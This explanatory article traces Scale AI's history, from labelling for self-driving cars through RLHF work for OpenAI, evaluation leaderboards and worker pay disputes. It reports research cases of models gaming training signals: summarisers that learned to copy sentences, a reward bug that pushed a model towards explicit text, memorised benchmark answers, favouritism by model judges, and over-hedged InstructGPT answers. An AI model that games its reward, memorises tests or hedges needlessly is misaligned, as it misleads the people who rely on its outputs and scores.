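# How Alexandr Wang built Scale AI into a supplier of data for artificial intelligence

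## How did Scale AI begin, and why did it turn to self-driving cars?

Scale AI is an American company that pays people, mostly freelancers, to mark up photographs, write example answers and grade what AI systems produce. It sells the results to the companies and government agencies that build or test those systems. Alexandr Wang and Lucy Guo founded it in 2016, when Wang was 19. Under Wang, it first supplied self-driving car companies and later the laboratories that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In June 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, and Wang left to lead Meta's AI work.

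By then Wang had spent years describing Scale as infrastructure for the whole AI industry, but when the company launched in 2016 it sold something much more modest.

### Why someone has to draw the boxes

Scale's work for carmakers supported supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that come with the right answer. The model is, roughly, a very large set of adjustable numbers. Given a photograph, it produces a guess, such as "pedestrian, here". The training program measures the error between the guess and the right answer, then adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it. After enough photographs, the model does reasonably well on photographs that weren't used in training. This kind of training can't start without the right answers, because the program needs them to measure the error.

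In some businesses, users supply the answers a model should learn just by using the product. Wang's example, in Stanford eCorner's *Better AI Through Better Data* (2022), was that people show a ranking system what they wanted when they click on a search result or a video. Driving doesn't produce a similar record of where the pedestrians are, so someone has to go back through the recordings and mark them. Adding such answers to raw data is called data annotation, or labelling. Software Engineering Daily's *Scale Self-Driving with Alexandr Wang* describes a typical task, in which a worker receives a picture of a crowded intersection and circles all the pedestrians.

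Labelling data for self-driving cars involves more than drawing circles. Scale labelled nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings that the self-driving company nuTonomy made in Boston and Singapore. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) report in *nuScenes* that each car carried six cameras, five radars and one lidar, a spinning laser scanner that measures the distance to whatever its beams hit. On average, a single instant in the dataset includes 20 vehicles and 7 pedestrians.

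The simplest label is a rectangle in the camera image. The annotator draws it around a pedestrian and picks "pedestrian" from a list, and the computer stores the category and four numbers for the rectangle. *Training Data For Self Driving Cars With Scale* (Wang, 2017) gives a sample instruction for this kind of task: "Draw a tight box around each car and pedestrian." The box needs to be tight because a model trained on loose boxes will learn to include the pavement around a person.

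A rectangle drawn around a pedestrian in a photograph mostly shows which direction the pedestrian is in. A small figure might be a child close by or an adult on the far side of the junction. Lidar measures the distance. It produces a point cloud, which AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, defines as a set of points with x, y and z coordinates. The annotator sees the junction as dots on a screen, finds the clump that belongs to the pedestrian and fits a three-dimensional box, called a cuboid, around it. A nuScenes cuboid takes seven numbers: three for position, three for width, length and height, and one for yaw, the direction the object faces. Yaw matters because two cars with the same outline can be about to drive in opposite directions.

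Distant objects are harder to label because they return fewer lidar points. An object 3 metres away can return as many as 12,000 points and one 80 metres away at most 100, but the nuScenes rule was to label anything hit by even one lidar or radar point. Camera images help to show what those points are. Caesar and colleagues also compared a detection program that used only lidar with one that used only camera images, on a score where 100% is perfect. The lidar program scored higher on cars, 68.4% to 47.8%, but on bicycles, which are thin and return few points, it scored 1.1% to the camera program's 24.5%. The camera program had also had extra training on rare objects.

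Finally, a second person checks the labels for errors, such as a missed cyclist, a loose box or a van marked as a truck. Caesar and colleagues mention several validation steps and thank staff at nuTonomy, the customer, for inspecting the data. The whole process is repeated for every labelled instant, and the dataset has two of these for each second of driving. The total was 1.4 million cuboids for five and a half hours on the road, or about 70 per second.

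By 2019, Bloomberg Businessweek reported, Scale's software made a first pass at marking up the pictures and contract workers finished them. People still do some of this work by hand. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving*, which presents a driving dataset released in 2026, reports 10,000 working hours of in-house annotation, with people reviewing the finished street maps by hand.

### Two accounts of the founding

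Wang has told the story of Scale's origin many times, most fully in Stratechery's *An Interview with Scale AI CEO Alex Wang* (2024). Wang, the son of two physicists at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, left high school a year early and worked for a year as an engineer at Quora, the question-and-answer site, mostly on making it faster. Quora shared with all its staff the results of its A/B tests, experiments that show different users different versions of a page. Wang noticed that changing the colour of a button could do about as much good as making the site 20% faster, which was far harder. He concluded that choosing the right problem matters much more than solving it cleverly.

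At MIT, Wang tried to build a program that could read emotion from a photograph of a face. He took tutorial code written for a different image recognition task and changed only the dataset, replacing it with one of faces. Twelve hours later, on one rented graphics chip, he had a network that he said "smashed" the other methods. Improving it meant working on the data by opening the images, checking the labels and finding new pictures to label, which he found "incredibly painful".

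The other experiment was a camera inside a refrigerator, and accounts of it differ. At Stanford in 2022, Wang said the camera was meant to catch roommates stealing food and that he gave up after two hours. In Index Ventures' *Scale AI*, a 2023 profile from one of the company's investors, it was meant to warn him when the milk ran low, and the project lasted a few weeks. In both versions, he ended up with too little data. Wang says this led to the business. Many clever people were working on chips and algorithms but very few on data, while AWS (rented computing) and Stripe (online payments) had shown how well a company could do by making an ugly job easy for programmers.

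Neither experiment appears in the 2016 launch documents. In *Interview with Lucy Guo the COO and Co-Founder of Scale!*, Guo told Sonny that the pair got into Y Combinator, an investor that runs a short programme for new start-ups, with a healthcare assistant that would find good doctors and book appointments. She said they spent all their time phoning doctors and none building the product, and wished they had an API, a way for one program to send requests to another, for human work.

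Wang was saying much the same thing then. Scale appeared on Product Hunt, a site where start-ups announce products, in June 2016. In the comments under David's listing, *Scale*, Wang wrote that the idea came out of the struggle to book doctors' appointments, that it had started as a tool for chatbots, and that the founders had been working on it for little more than a week. The service handled transcription, categorisation and phone calls at a flat 50 cents each. (The listing's own blurb includes image annotation among the tasks. Wang's summary of what the product could do at launch doesn't.)

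A month later, Y Combinator's *Scale is an API for human labor* (2016) described a service that let companies request a person on demand, with one line of code, to extract data, make calls or categorise items. Wang dismissed its rival, Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace for small online jobs, as 40% spam. Guo traced the idea this time to Quora and Snapchat, where people checked flagged posts by hand. She remarked that companies still short of training data were using humans for tasks they claimed AI was doing. Wang hoped eventually to automate 90% of requests, but the long-term vision he gave was to power any human process at any company, not specifically to supply data for AI.

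The documents support the account in which Wang and Guo settled on data labelling after they had started the company. Jared Friedman, the Y Combinator partner who worked with them, said they spent most of that first summer working out what to build (Goldman and Garfinkle, 2025, *Inside the rise of Alexandr Wang and Meta's $14 billion bet*). When Scale AI announced a funding round in August 2018, however, it wrote that its founders had devoted themselves to data labelling from the start. The student experiments may well have happened as Wang describes, and they would help explain why he saw the value of labelling when customers began asking for it. But they are weak evidence that he and Guo set up the company to do it.

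### From phone calls to point clouds

Customers soon began sending requests. Sarah Guo, an investor whose pool house was the founders' first office, recalled in *Alexandr Wang is now leading Meta's AI dream team* (Goldman, 2025) that Lucy Guo (no relation) had set her phone to buzz with each new request. She said that once researchers decided they wanted the data, requests came so fast that the phone overheated and died.

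In September 2016 Scale launched an image recognition service in which people drew boxes around objects. A reader of Kan's post, *Scale Image Recognition API*, asked whether it could build training sets for machine learning. Wang replied, three months after the launch, that this was "probably one of the first things it was used for". But the founders had not yet settled on labelling for cars, and the next launch on Product Hunt's *Scale* page was an audio transcription service.

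The earliest evidence that a carmaker used Scale is a January 2017 post in which Wang wrote that one of the world's largest automobile companies, which he did not name, was already using it. He wrote that, for this customer, Scale made the test for workers harder so that their boxes fell within a pixel of the object. Its engineers also found that workers were losing time waiting for pictures to load, so they made the software fetch the next picture in advance.

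Scale then launched a product for self-driving companies in June 2017. In *Scale Self-Driving Training API*, Wang called good training data one of the biggest bottlenecks for these companies, which otherwise had to hire an outsourcing firm or build their own labelling team. Asked for a notable customer, he named Cruise, General Motors' self-driving unit. In February 2018, Scale added three-dimensional labelling, with cuboids for lidar and radar data. Harris (2018), in *Sensor Fusion Annotation autonomous vehicle API launches*, lists six other kinds of label Scale sold by then, including lane lines and a category for every pixel of an image, and names Voyage as a customer alongside Cruise.

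By August 2018 Scale said it had labelled 200,000 miles of driving, and it named Cruise, Lyft, Zoox and nuTonomy as partners. Reports of how many vehicle customers it had vary from "dozens" in Harris's article to "more than a dozen key players" in SiliconANGLE's later that year. Toyota is also well documented as a customer. A customer page from Scale AI says the Toyota Research Institute made Scale its main labelling provider, and Wang named both General Motors and Toyota in Accel's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang on the most powerful technological advancement*, recorded in 2023. The 2018 announcement doesn't mention Uber or Aurora, which were also prominent in self-driving. Index Ventures, a Scale investor, mentions an earlier stake in Aurora in *Powering the Future of AI Safely and Ambitiously*, but that doesn't show that Aurora was a Scale customer.

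Scale turned to self-driving cars mostly because the field was well funded. Wang told Stratechery that in 2016 self-driving was drawing billions of dollars and that nothing else in AI was getting much funding. He had an interest in making the choice sound obvious, but deals from the time support his account. The car-parts maker Aptiv paid more than $400 million for nuTonomy alone. Self-driving companies also needed an enormous number of labels. In the nuScenes driving dataset, the most common kind of object appears about 10,000 times as often as the rarest, so a company that wants its cars to recognise the rare ones has to collect and label a great deal of ordinary traffic.

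The work also needed little specialist knowledge. Almost anyone can tell a cyclist from a lamp post, and Wang said people all over the world could do the job effectively. Workers needed practice with the tool to fit a cuboid to a few dozen dots, and Scale tested them, but they did not need professional training. This let Scale recruit very widely through a freelance platform called Remotasks.

Other companies could see the same opportunity. Y Combinator's *CrowdAI Builds Smarter Image Recognition* introduces another start-up from the same programme, which labelled images for self-driving companies and said its software did 95% of the work. Scale had to seek out customers, and Wang remembers walking from booth to booth at a computer vision conference with a demo on a laptop. The timing was also lucky. Dogtown Media's *Startup That Uses Humans to Train AI Just Nabbed $18M in Investments* quotes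 Wang as saying in 2018 that self-driving "really took off after we launched".

Guo left in 2018, and accounts differ on why. A source told Goldman and Garfinkle that the founders clashed and the board sided with Wang. Contrary Research quotes Guo as attributing her departure to a "division in culture and ambition alignment".

### Defence work and the first specialists

Scale began working for the US government in about 2020. Wang told Stratechery that this was partly because he had grown up around a weapons laboratory, and partly because he thought the military would be slow to adopt AI while many technology companies refused to help it. The work also made commercial sense, because the government was another large customer with a lot of unlabelled images.

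The Department of Defense signed its first contract with Scale that year. The early work was labelling data to train programs that pick out objects in military imagery, but the later deals were largely for software. In January 2022 Scale won a $250 million agreement to give federal agencies access to its tools. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps adopted Donovan, Scale's language-model product, for a classified network in May 2023. In March 2025 the Pentagon chose Scale for Thunderforge, a project that uses AI to help plan the movements of ships and aircraft.

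That labelling was unlike anything Scale had done for carmakers. The images came from specialised sensors and showed things most people have never had to recognise, such as the movements of foreign troops, so freelancers who were excellent at labelling pedestrians would have been of little use. Scale set up a facility in St. Louis, separate from its worldwide workforce, and staffed it largely with people trained to read this kind of data. Wang called the new work "doubly difficult", because Scale now had to find people with rare knowledge as well as get careful, consistent labels from large groups of people.

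He also says the company learned from it that nearly all labelling would become specialised. He said this in 2024, when Scale was paying experts to improve language models, and the lesson may have been less clear in 2020. But by his account, the St. Louis staff were the first people Scale needed for what they knew or could learn about a particular field.

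## What did Scale supply to the laboratories building language models?

In 2019, Scale collected human judgments for OpenAI, which was testing a way to train language models on people's preferences. Freelancers read a few lines from a book and four possible continuations, then picked the happiest one, a choice with no single right answer. Much of Scale's later work for AI laboratories grew out of this method.

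### How a model learns from people's choices

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. This makes it good at continuing a document, which isn't the same as doing what someone asks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to write a story in French about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, and it produced three more story ideas instead.

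Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model to give answers that people prefer. In OpenAI's 2022 version, people first write good answers to a set of prompts (the requests that users type), and the model learns to imitate those answers. This step is supervised learning again, but the label is a piece of writing, such as an email or a summary, instead of a box drawn around a pedestrian.

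Next, the model produces several answers to the same prompt and a person ranks them. OpenAI tried marks out of ten in an early version of the 2019 experiment, but *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that good labellers used the scale differently from one another and that their marks drifted as the model changed.

People can't rank every answer that a model produces in training. The last stage of training for InstructGPT, the model that Ouyang and colleagues built, ran through 256,000 of them. OpenAI therefore used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and predicts how highly people would rate the answer. For each pair of answers, the training program tries to make this number small:

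$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the person preferred, and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. The reward model gives an answer the score $r_\theta(x, y)$, where $\theta$ is the model's adjustable numbers. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the gap between the two scores into the probability that a person would prefer $y_w$.

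Suppose the prompt asks for an email turning down an invitation, and the reward model gives a polite draft 1.5 and a curt one 0.5. Only the gap between the scores matters. Here it is 1, so the model puts the chance that a person prefers the polite draft at $\sigma(1)$, or about 73%. If the labeller does prefer it, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or about 0.31, and the scores barely need to change. If the labeller prefers the curt draft, the gap becomes −1, the loss is about 1.31, and training pushes the scores towards the labeller's choice nearly three times as hard.

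OpenAI had its labellers rank four to nine answers at a time, because one ranking contains many pairs. Four answers make six pairs and nine make 36, and the program averages the loss over all of them.

In the last stage, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. The program also subtracts a penalty as the model drifts from how it wrote before this stage. When Ziegler and colleagues left out the penalty in a trial that rewarded cheerfulness, they got text like "flowed instantly easily easily easily". In another run, a bug reversed the reward. While the researchers slept, the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, because the labellers had been told to rate such text very low.

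### Scale's part in OpenAI's experiments

Scale collected all the human labels for the 2019 experiments on OpenAI's GPT-2. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions and about 100 example comparisons. Scale then taught the task to a few trusted workers. When several of them agreed on the answer to a question, Scale added that question to the freelancers' work as a hidden test. It dropped freelancers who did badly on these tests.

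Quality control was difficult because even careful people disagreed. When two of the researchers each chose the best of four texts, they agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The researchers agreed with Scale's labellers only about 40% of the time. The choices were still good enough to train on. People preferred the continuations of a model trained on 5,000 comparisons to those of the original model 86% of the time.

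The work on summaries went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, OpenAI's models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and Ziegler and colleagues called them "smart copiers". Labellers preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones by 84% to 16% for news articles and 96% to 4% for Reddit posts. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and a copied sentence is quick to check for accuracy. The researchers blamed the quality of the data, though they had made Scale's job harder by asking for very fast answers while the model was still training.

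InstructGPT, in 2022, was closer to a modern chatbot. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale and Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. The dataset of written answers covered about 13,000 prompts, and the rankings covered about 33,000. The last stage of training used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. In 85% of comparisons, labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, which was the same size. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth as many adjustable numbers as GPT-3.

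That result made human feedback look inexpensive for what it achieved. A separate group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so its appeal was not limited to the people whose taste had shaped it, although both groups came from the same two suppliers. OpenAI had asked labellers to reward humility, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was why InstructGPT hedged so much. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately.

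In *Scale's Series F*, a May 2024 funding announcement, Wang (2024) wrote that Scale "partnered with OpenAI" in the first RLHF experiments on GPT-2 and "scaled these techniques to InstructGPT and beyond". The first claim is mostly accurate. Scale ran the labelling and its quality checks, and Ziegler and colleagues thank its staff by name in their paper on the experiments. But all eight authors were at OpenAI, and RLHF came from earlier research on simulated robots and Atari games.

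For InstructGPT, OpenAI screened the labellers, wrote their instructions, built the labelling software and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Scale was mainly a recruiter, one of two that supplied the 40 labellers, and Ouyang and colleagues don't report how many came from each. Scale's work was useful, but OpenAI scaled the technique.

In August 2023 Scale began selling help to OpenAI's customers as well as labour to OpenAI. OpenAI had just started letting businesses fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, which means training it further on their own examples. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI named Scale its "preferred partner" for this a day later. OpenAI cited Scale's experience in helping businesses use their data, and promised that the data would still belong to the customer and would not be used to train other models.

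### Marking every step

InstructGPT's labellers generally skipped a prompt if they lacked the expertise to judge it. As models improved, laboratories increasingly needed help with such prompts. Scale began recruiting people with specialist knowledge, many through a platform called Outlier, to write and check answers in their own fields.

The tasks also became more detailed. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark each line of a model's solutions to competition mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral. One problem asks for the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. A model might correctly reach 5x = 6x − 14 and then wrongly conclude that x = 7. Marking each line identifies the step where the model made the mistake, while checking the final answer shows only that it made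 one.

OpenAI trained a reward model on about 800,000 of these marks, covering 75,000 solutions. The reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the estimates, so a solution with three steps at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 scores about 0.16. OpenAI then had a language model attempt each problem many times and kept the attempt with the highest score. On recent science and mathematics exams, this method got 72.9% of questions right, against 63.8% with a reward model trained only on final answers. The two reward models had different training data, but marking steps also gave better results in a smaller experiment that removed this difference.

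Before most of the marking began, labellers had to answer 30 test questions and match the researchers' own marks at least 75% of the time. Lightman and colleagues thank "the team at Scale" along with the labellers, but do not describe what Scale did. OpenAI again designed the task. It also reduced the number of labels it needed by showing people mainly wrong solutions that the current reward model had rated highly. The researchers estimated that this made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

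By 2024 Wang was most interested in agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a search engine. In George and Wang (2024), *Unlocking AI's Future*, he complained that there was "no agent data on the internet". People publish a finished chart, but rarely a record of looking up the figures, writing a script, hitting an error and trying again. He said models at the time were really bad at using several tools in a row, though they have since become much better at it.

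Scale's researchers made such records for *ToolComp* (2025), a test of models that use several tools. At each step the model writes down a thought, an action and the input for that action, and an annotator marks each one as correct or incorrect. The annotator rewrites anything incorrect, and the model continues from the corrected version. The finished record contains every step to the answer, along with each mistake and its correction. To do this, the annotator has to understand the whole task, which is much harder than choosing the happiest of four sentences.

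Software can also supply step-by-step marks. Lightman and colleagues saw no simple way to automate them in 2023, but *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes several later methods, including formal verification software that replaces human annotators. For *PRO-Step* (2026), a language model marked the steps of a system that searches for information, and researchers checked 50 of the system's attempts by hand. They agreed with 84% of the marks. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer but only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning, which the researchers attributed to the subjectivity of those judgements. If that is typical, the marking that is hardest to automate may also be the marking on which people disagree most.

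### Testing the models

Laboratories also need to know what their models can't yet do, and Scale made testing for this a second line of work. In November 2023 the company set up the Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab (SEAL) under Summer Yue, who had led RLHF research for Google's Bard chatbot.

Many of the questions used to test language models are on the internet, so a model may have been trained on them and memorized the answers. In one of Scale's first studies, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) checked for this with GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI had published in 2021. They had people write a new set in the same style, called GSM1k, without help from a language model. One problem is to find the price that six shares bought at 40 dollars each must reach to make a profit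 of 24 dollars.

The comparison only works if the new problems are as hard as the old ones. Annotators wrote 2,108 problems, and other people solved each one without seeing the intended answer. Scale threw out any problem on which the two answers differed. After a further audit and some trimming to match the size of the answers in GSM8k, 1,205 were left. Given four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes they solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

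Some models nevertheless did up to 8% worse on it. The drops were most consistent in Microsoft's Phi models and those of the French company Mistral. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of the old problems also tended to drop more, which suggests they had memorised some of those problems. But the leading models of the time showed almost no drop, and even Phi-2, which fell by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems, so memorisation could not account for all of its ability.

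Scale kept GSM1k private and used it for one of four leaderboards it launched in May 2024 (Scale AI, *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards*, 2024). The others covered coding, following instructions and, according to *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests*, Spanish. The leaderboards ranked 11 models from five companies.

Scale's best-known test is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions across many subjects. Scale made it with the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose director, Dan Hendrycks, had endorsed the SEAL leaderboards at their launch. When *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, the best score on the full set of questions was 8%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. That model could use tools, so the two scores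 aren't strictly comparable, but the best models still improved greatly in under two years.

Governments also wanted AI models tested. In 2025 Scale AI announced that it had become the first independent model evaluator for the US AI Safety Institute, a government body set up to research and test advanced AI. The company also signed a memorandum with South Korea's AI safety institute (Scale AI, 2025).

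In September 2025, Scale launched SEAL Showdown, a ranking of AI models based on votes from people in more than 100 countries. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) quotes a Scale product manager as saying the voters were unpaid but got free access to leading models.

Since March 2026 this research has been part of a larger group, Scale Labs. *Introducing Scale Labs* (Liu, 2026) describes tests in which agents work on real software. They answer questions about a large codebase, write tests for it or reorganise it without changing what it does. Another test leaves out part of the instructions to see whether an agent notices and asks. Liu also writes that OpenAI now recommends Scale's SWE-Bench Pro in place of an older coding test.

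### Grading one's own customers

When Scale launched its leaderboards, it called itself a "third-party model evaluator", but it was also selling training data to some of the companies it ranked. OpenAI was a customer, and SiliconANGLE's *Scale AI publishes its first LLM Leaderboards* (2024) reported that OpenAI's models came first on three of the four leaderboards. OpenAI's models were among the strongest available, so this isn't evidence of favouritism, but people might still question whether Scale was impartial.

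*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) describes two ways the rankings could be biased. Scale has a financial reason to write tests that suit its customers' models. Even if everyone is honest, the same pool of people may write the training data and judge the results, and so prefer models that have learned their habits. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI had already called it "perilous" to have Scale's labellers judge a model that Scale's labellers had trained.

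Bansal and Maini tried to measure this effect by having two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stand in for rival data companies. Each model wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on each set. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the two copies on about 800 new questions. GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on its own answers 50.7% of the time, while Claude preferred that copy 39.1% of the time.

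The gap of nearly 12 points could reorder a close ranking, but it's weak evidence about Scale. Language models are known to favour their own writing, and human experts may not do so to the same degree. The experiment also can't show how much of the gap comes from each judge. Bansal and Maini note that they don't see the effect in SEAL's actual rankings.

Most of Scale's safeguards are meant to keep the questions secret. To test a company's model, Scale usually has to send the questions to that company's computers, where the company could save them. So a model can normally join a leaderboard only the first time its developer encounters the questions. Scale sometimes makes exceptions for major launches, and marks those models in grey. It also tests its evaluators' expertise and publishes its methods, and in 2024 it said it planned to bring in outside reviewers.

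These rules make it harder for a laboratory to cheat, but they do much less about Scale's own incentives, because Scale knows both the secret questions and the training data it has sold. Bansal and Maini suggest that evaluators should declare their financial ties, and that companies that help train models shouldn't also test them.

GSM1k is probably the best evidence in Scale's favour. In May 2024, the same month that Wang named Microsoft and Meta as customers, Scale's researchers first reported signs of memorisation in Microsoft's Phi models and some of Meta's Llama models. A company intent on flattering its customers is unlikely to have published that. But arithmetic problems have one right answer, so they leave less room for bias than asking experts which of two essays is better. The conflict of interest also became harder to dismiss in June 2025, when Meta agreed to buy 49% of Scale,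 which was already ranking Meta's models on its leaderboards.

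## How did Scale make money, who did the work and who invested?

In June 2024, Wang described Scale's business to Stratechery as a "pseudo-marketplace". Companies that needed data bought it from Scale, which turned each request into tasks, found freelancers to do them and checked the results. Unlike guests and hosts on Airbnb, the companies and the freelancers, whom Scale calls contributors, didn't make deals with each other.

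According to Contrary Research, a customer using Scale's self-service product uploads its data, chooses the labels it wants and writes instructions with good and bad examples. Scale's workers label a small trial batch and comment on the instructions, so the customer can fix unclear rules before the main batch. Scale trains workers for the main batch and tests them periodically. Large customers negotiate a price that depends on the amount and type of data.

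Wang came to think that about 70% of the difficulty at Scale lay in training people, communicating with them and giving them reasons to do good work. He had expected the software to be the hard part, and after building the first version of the app he thought the rest would be "shockingly easy" because he only had to get people to use it. But people used it in very different ways. An early presentation to investors included a deliberately messy diagram of every system needed to train and manage them, as a warning to anyone thinking of copying Scale.

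The 70% is Wang's impression, not an accounting figure. He also argued that growth strengthened the business, because more customers paid for a wider network of experts, which attracted more customers. Contrary Research is less convinced, and describes labelling as a commodity business in which it is hard to gain any lasting advantage except efficiency.

### Where the margin came from

On each job, Scale keeps what the customer pays minus what the work costs, so it gains a lot by reducing the time people spend on each item. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a customer pays $2,000 for labels on 1,000 street photographs. Labellers earn $6 an hour and take ten minutes to label a photograph from scratch. If software draws the boxes first, they need only four minutes to correct them. Either way, a reviewer on $9 an hour spends two minutes checking each photograph.

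| | Labelling by hand | Correcting software's drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers' pay | $1,000 | $400 |
| Running the software | $0 | $50 |
| Reviewers' pay | $300 | $300 |
| Total cost | $1,300 | $750 |
| Left from $2,000 | $700 (35%) | $1,250 (62.5%) |

Scale could keep the extra $550, lower its price or spend the money on better labels. If the labellers leave mistakes in 50 photographs and a reviewer catches four out of five, the first review corrects 40 photographs for $300, or $7.50 each. A second review at the same price would correct eight of the remaining ten, at $37.50 each. Each further review costs more per corrected photograph, and at some point the customer will decide the labels are good enough.

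Wang described this trade-off as a Pareto curve, a line that shows the best quality available at each cost. He said Scale's "whole game" was to get the highest quality from a fixed budget. Drafting software raises the quality available at every cost. With drafts and two reviews, the job costs $1,050 and leaves two mistakes, while labelling by hand with one review costs $1,300 and leaves ten. This assumes that the drafts don't introduce mistakes, but they might, since automated labelling struggles with unusual cases.

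Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the work. Contrary Research, an outside firm, estimates Scale's at perhaps 50–60%, compared with an average of 75% for software companies. A gap like this makes sense because Scale has to pay people for every new batch of data, while a software company can serve another customer at little extra cost.

Drafts save more money when the workers are expensive. If an expert on $45 an hour takes an hour to write an answer, 1,000 answers cost $45,000. Drafts that halve the time save $22,500 in wages, compared with $600 in the photograph example. Wang told Stratechery that Scale wanted a model to write a first draft and an expert to criticise and edit it. He didn't expect synthetic data, which models produce without people, to replace the experts, because he thought data from one model could not improve another much beyond what the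 first could already do. He was selling the experts' time, so he had a commercial reason to take that view.

### Remotasks and Outlier

Scale set up Remotasks in 2017 to label images, mainly for self-driving cars, and opened facilities for it in Southeast Asia and Africa. It later created Outlier for work on language models. Goldman (2024) reported in *Scale AI secures $1B funding at $14B valuation* that people on Outlier included lawyers, accountants, poets and academics with doctorates, and that job listings offered about $30 to $60 an hour. When asked why someone with a doctorate would want to rate a chatbot's answers, Wang said they could have "truly society-level impact". By then, spending on generative AI accounted for 90% of Scale's business.

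It's hard to say how many people did the work. Wang told Stratechery that roughly 100,000 were doing expert tasks in June 2024. Contrary Research puts the number of Remotasks workers in Kenya, the Philippines and Venezuela at 240,000. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, puts Outlier alone at more than 900,000. These figures cover different groups and dates, and the largest may include many people who signed up but did very little.

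Some of the most serious complaints about Remotasks came from the Philippines, where Scale had set up a company called Smart Ecosystem Philippines in 2019 to run the platform. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that late payment was common and that some workers had received only a few per cent of what they were promised. After Remotasks expanded to India and Venezuela, competition pushed the pay for some tasks below one US cent. Many Filipino workers were freelancers, so the country's labour laws did not protect them.

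Scale replied that the Remotasks pay system was "continually improving" and that delays or interruptions to payments were "exceedingly rare", Goldman reports. Workers' accounts can show that people went unpaid, but not what share of payments arrived late. Scale has the payment records to calculate this share, but the statement Goldman quotes contains no figures.

In 2022, the Oxford Internet Institute found that Remotasks met the minimum standards of fair work on only one of ten criteria. The institute's Fairwork project rates platforms on criteria including pay, contracts and management, and awards a point only when it finds evidence that a platform meets the standard. A low score can therefore reflect missing evidence as well as bad practice, but one out of ten is still a very poor result.

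In early 2024 Remotasks shut down in several countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan, citing administrative and operational reasons. Critics had already accused the platform of abruptly cutting off workers' access and obscuring its connection to Scale.

### Disputes over pay and surveillance

Better-paid work in the United States also led to disputes. In December 2024 Steve McKinney, who had worked through Outlier, sued Scale in San Francisco. New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025) reports that McKinney alleged Scale attracted workers by promising $25 to $40 an hour, then used an algorithm to reduce their pay. According to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers, he also alleged that Scale took periodic screenshots of workers' computers and docked their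 pay when a task took longer than the company had estimated.

A time limit on pay would protect Scale's margin. In the photograph example, Scale pays for four minutes of correction. If the correction takes seven, the labeller earns about $3.40 an hour instead of $6, while Scale's cost stays the same. If McKinney was right, workers bore the cost when Scale underestimated how long a task would take.

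The case turned on whether contributors were really independent contractors. California presumes that a worker is an employee, with a right to a minimum wage and overtime, unless the company can prove three things:

- The company does not control how the person works.
- The work is outside the company's usual business.
- The person runs an independent business of the same kind.

The second would have been difficult for Scale, since labelling data was its usual business. But the court never had to decide, because Scale agreed to pay $12.5 million while denying liability. The court has given preliminary approval to the settlement, which covers people who worked as contributors while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. The sum is about 1.4% of Scale's 2024 revenue.

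Another worker filed a similar wage case in January 2025. The McKinney settlement covers California contributors generally, so it probably includes many of the same claims.

A separate lawsuit that month concerned psychological harm. Morgante (2025), in *AI Trainers Exposed to 'Deeply Unsettling' Content File Suit*, reported that contract workers were suing Scale, Outlier and Smart Ecosystem in federal court, saying the companies had not told them how disturbing the material would be. Some said they had to write prompts involving violence and abuse. The workers say the job caused depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder. Companies use disturbing material to teach a model what to filter out, and *Tasked with Troubling Content*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, explains that the model must be shown it repeatedly. The firm describes the case, *Schuster v. Scale AI*, as still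 before the court. The $12.5 million settlement dealt with the wage dispute.

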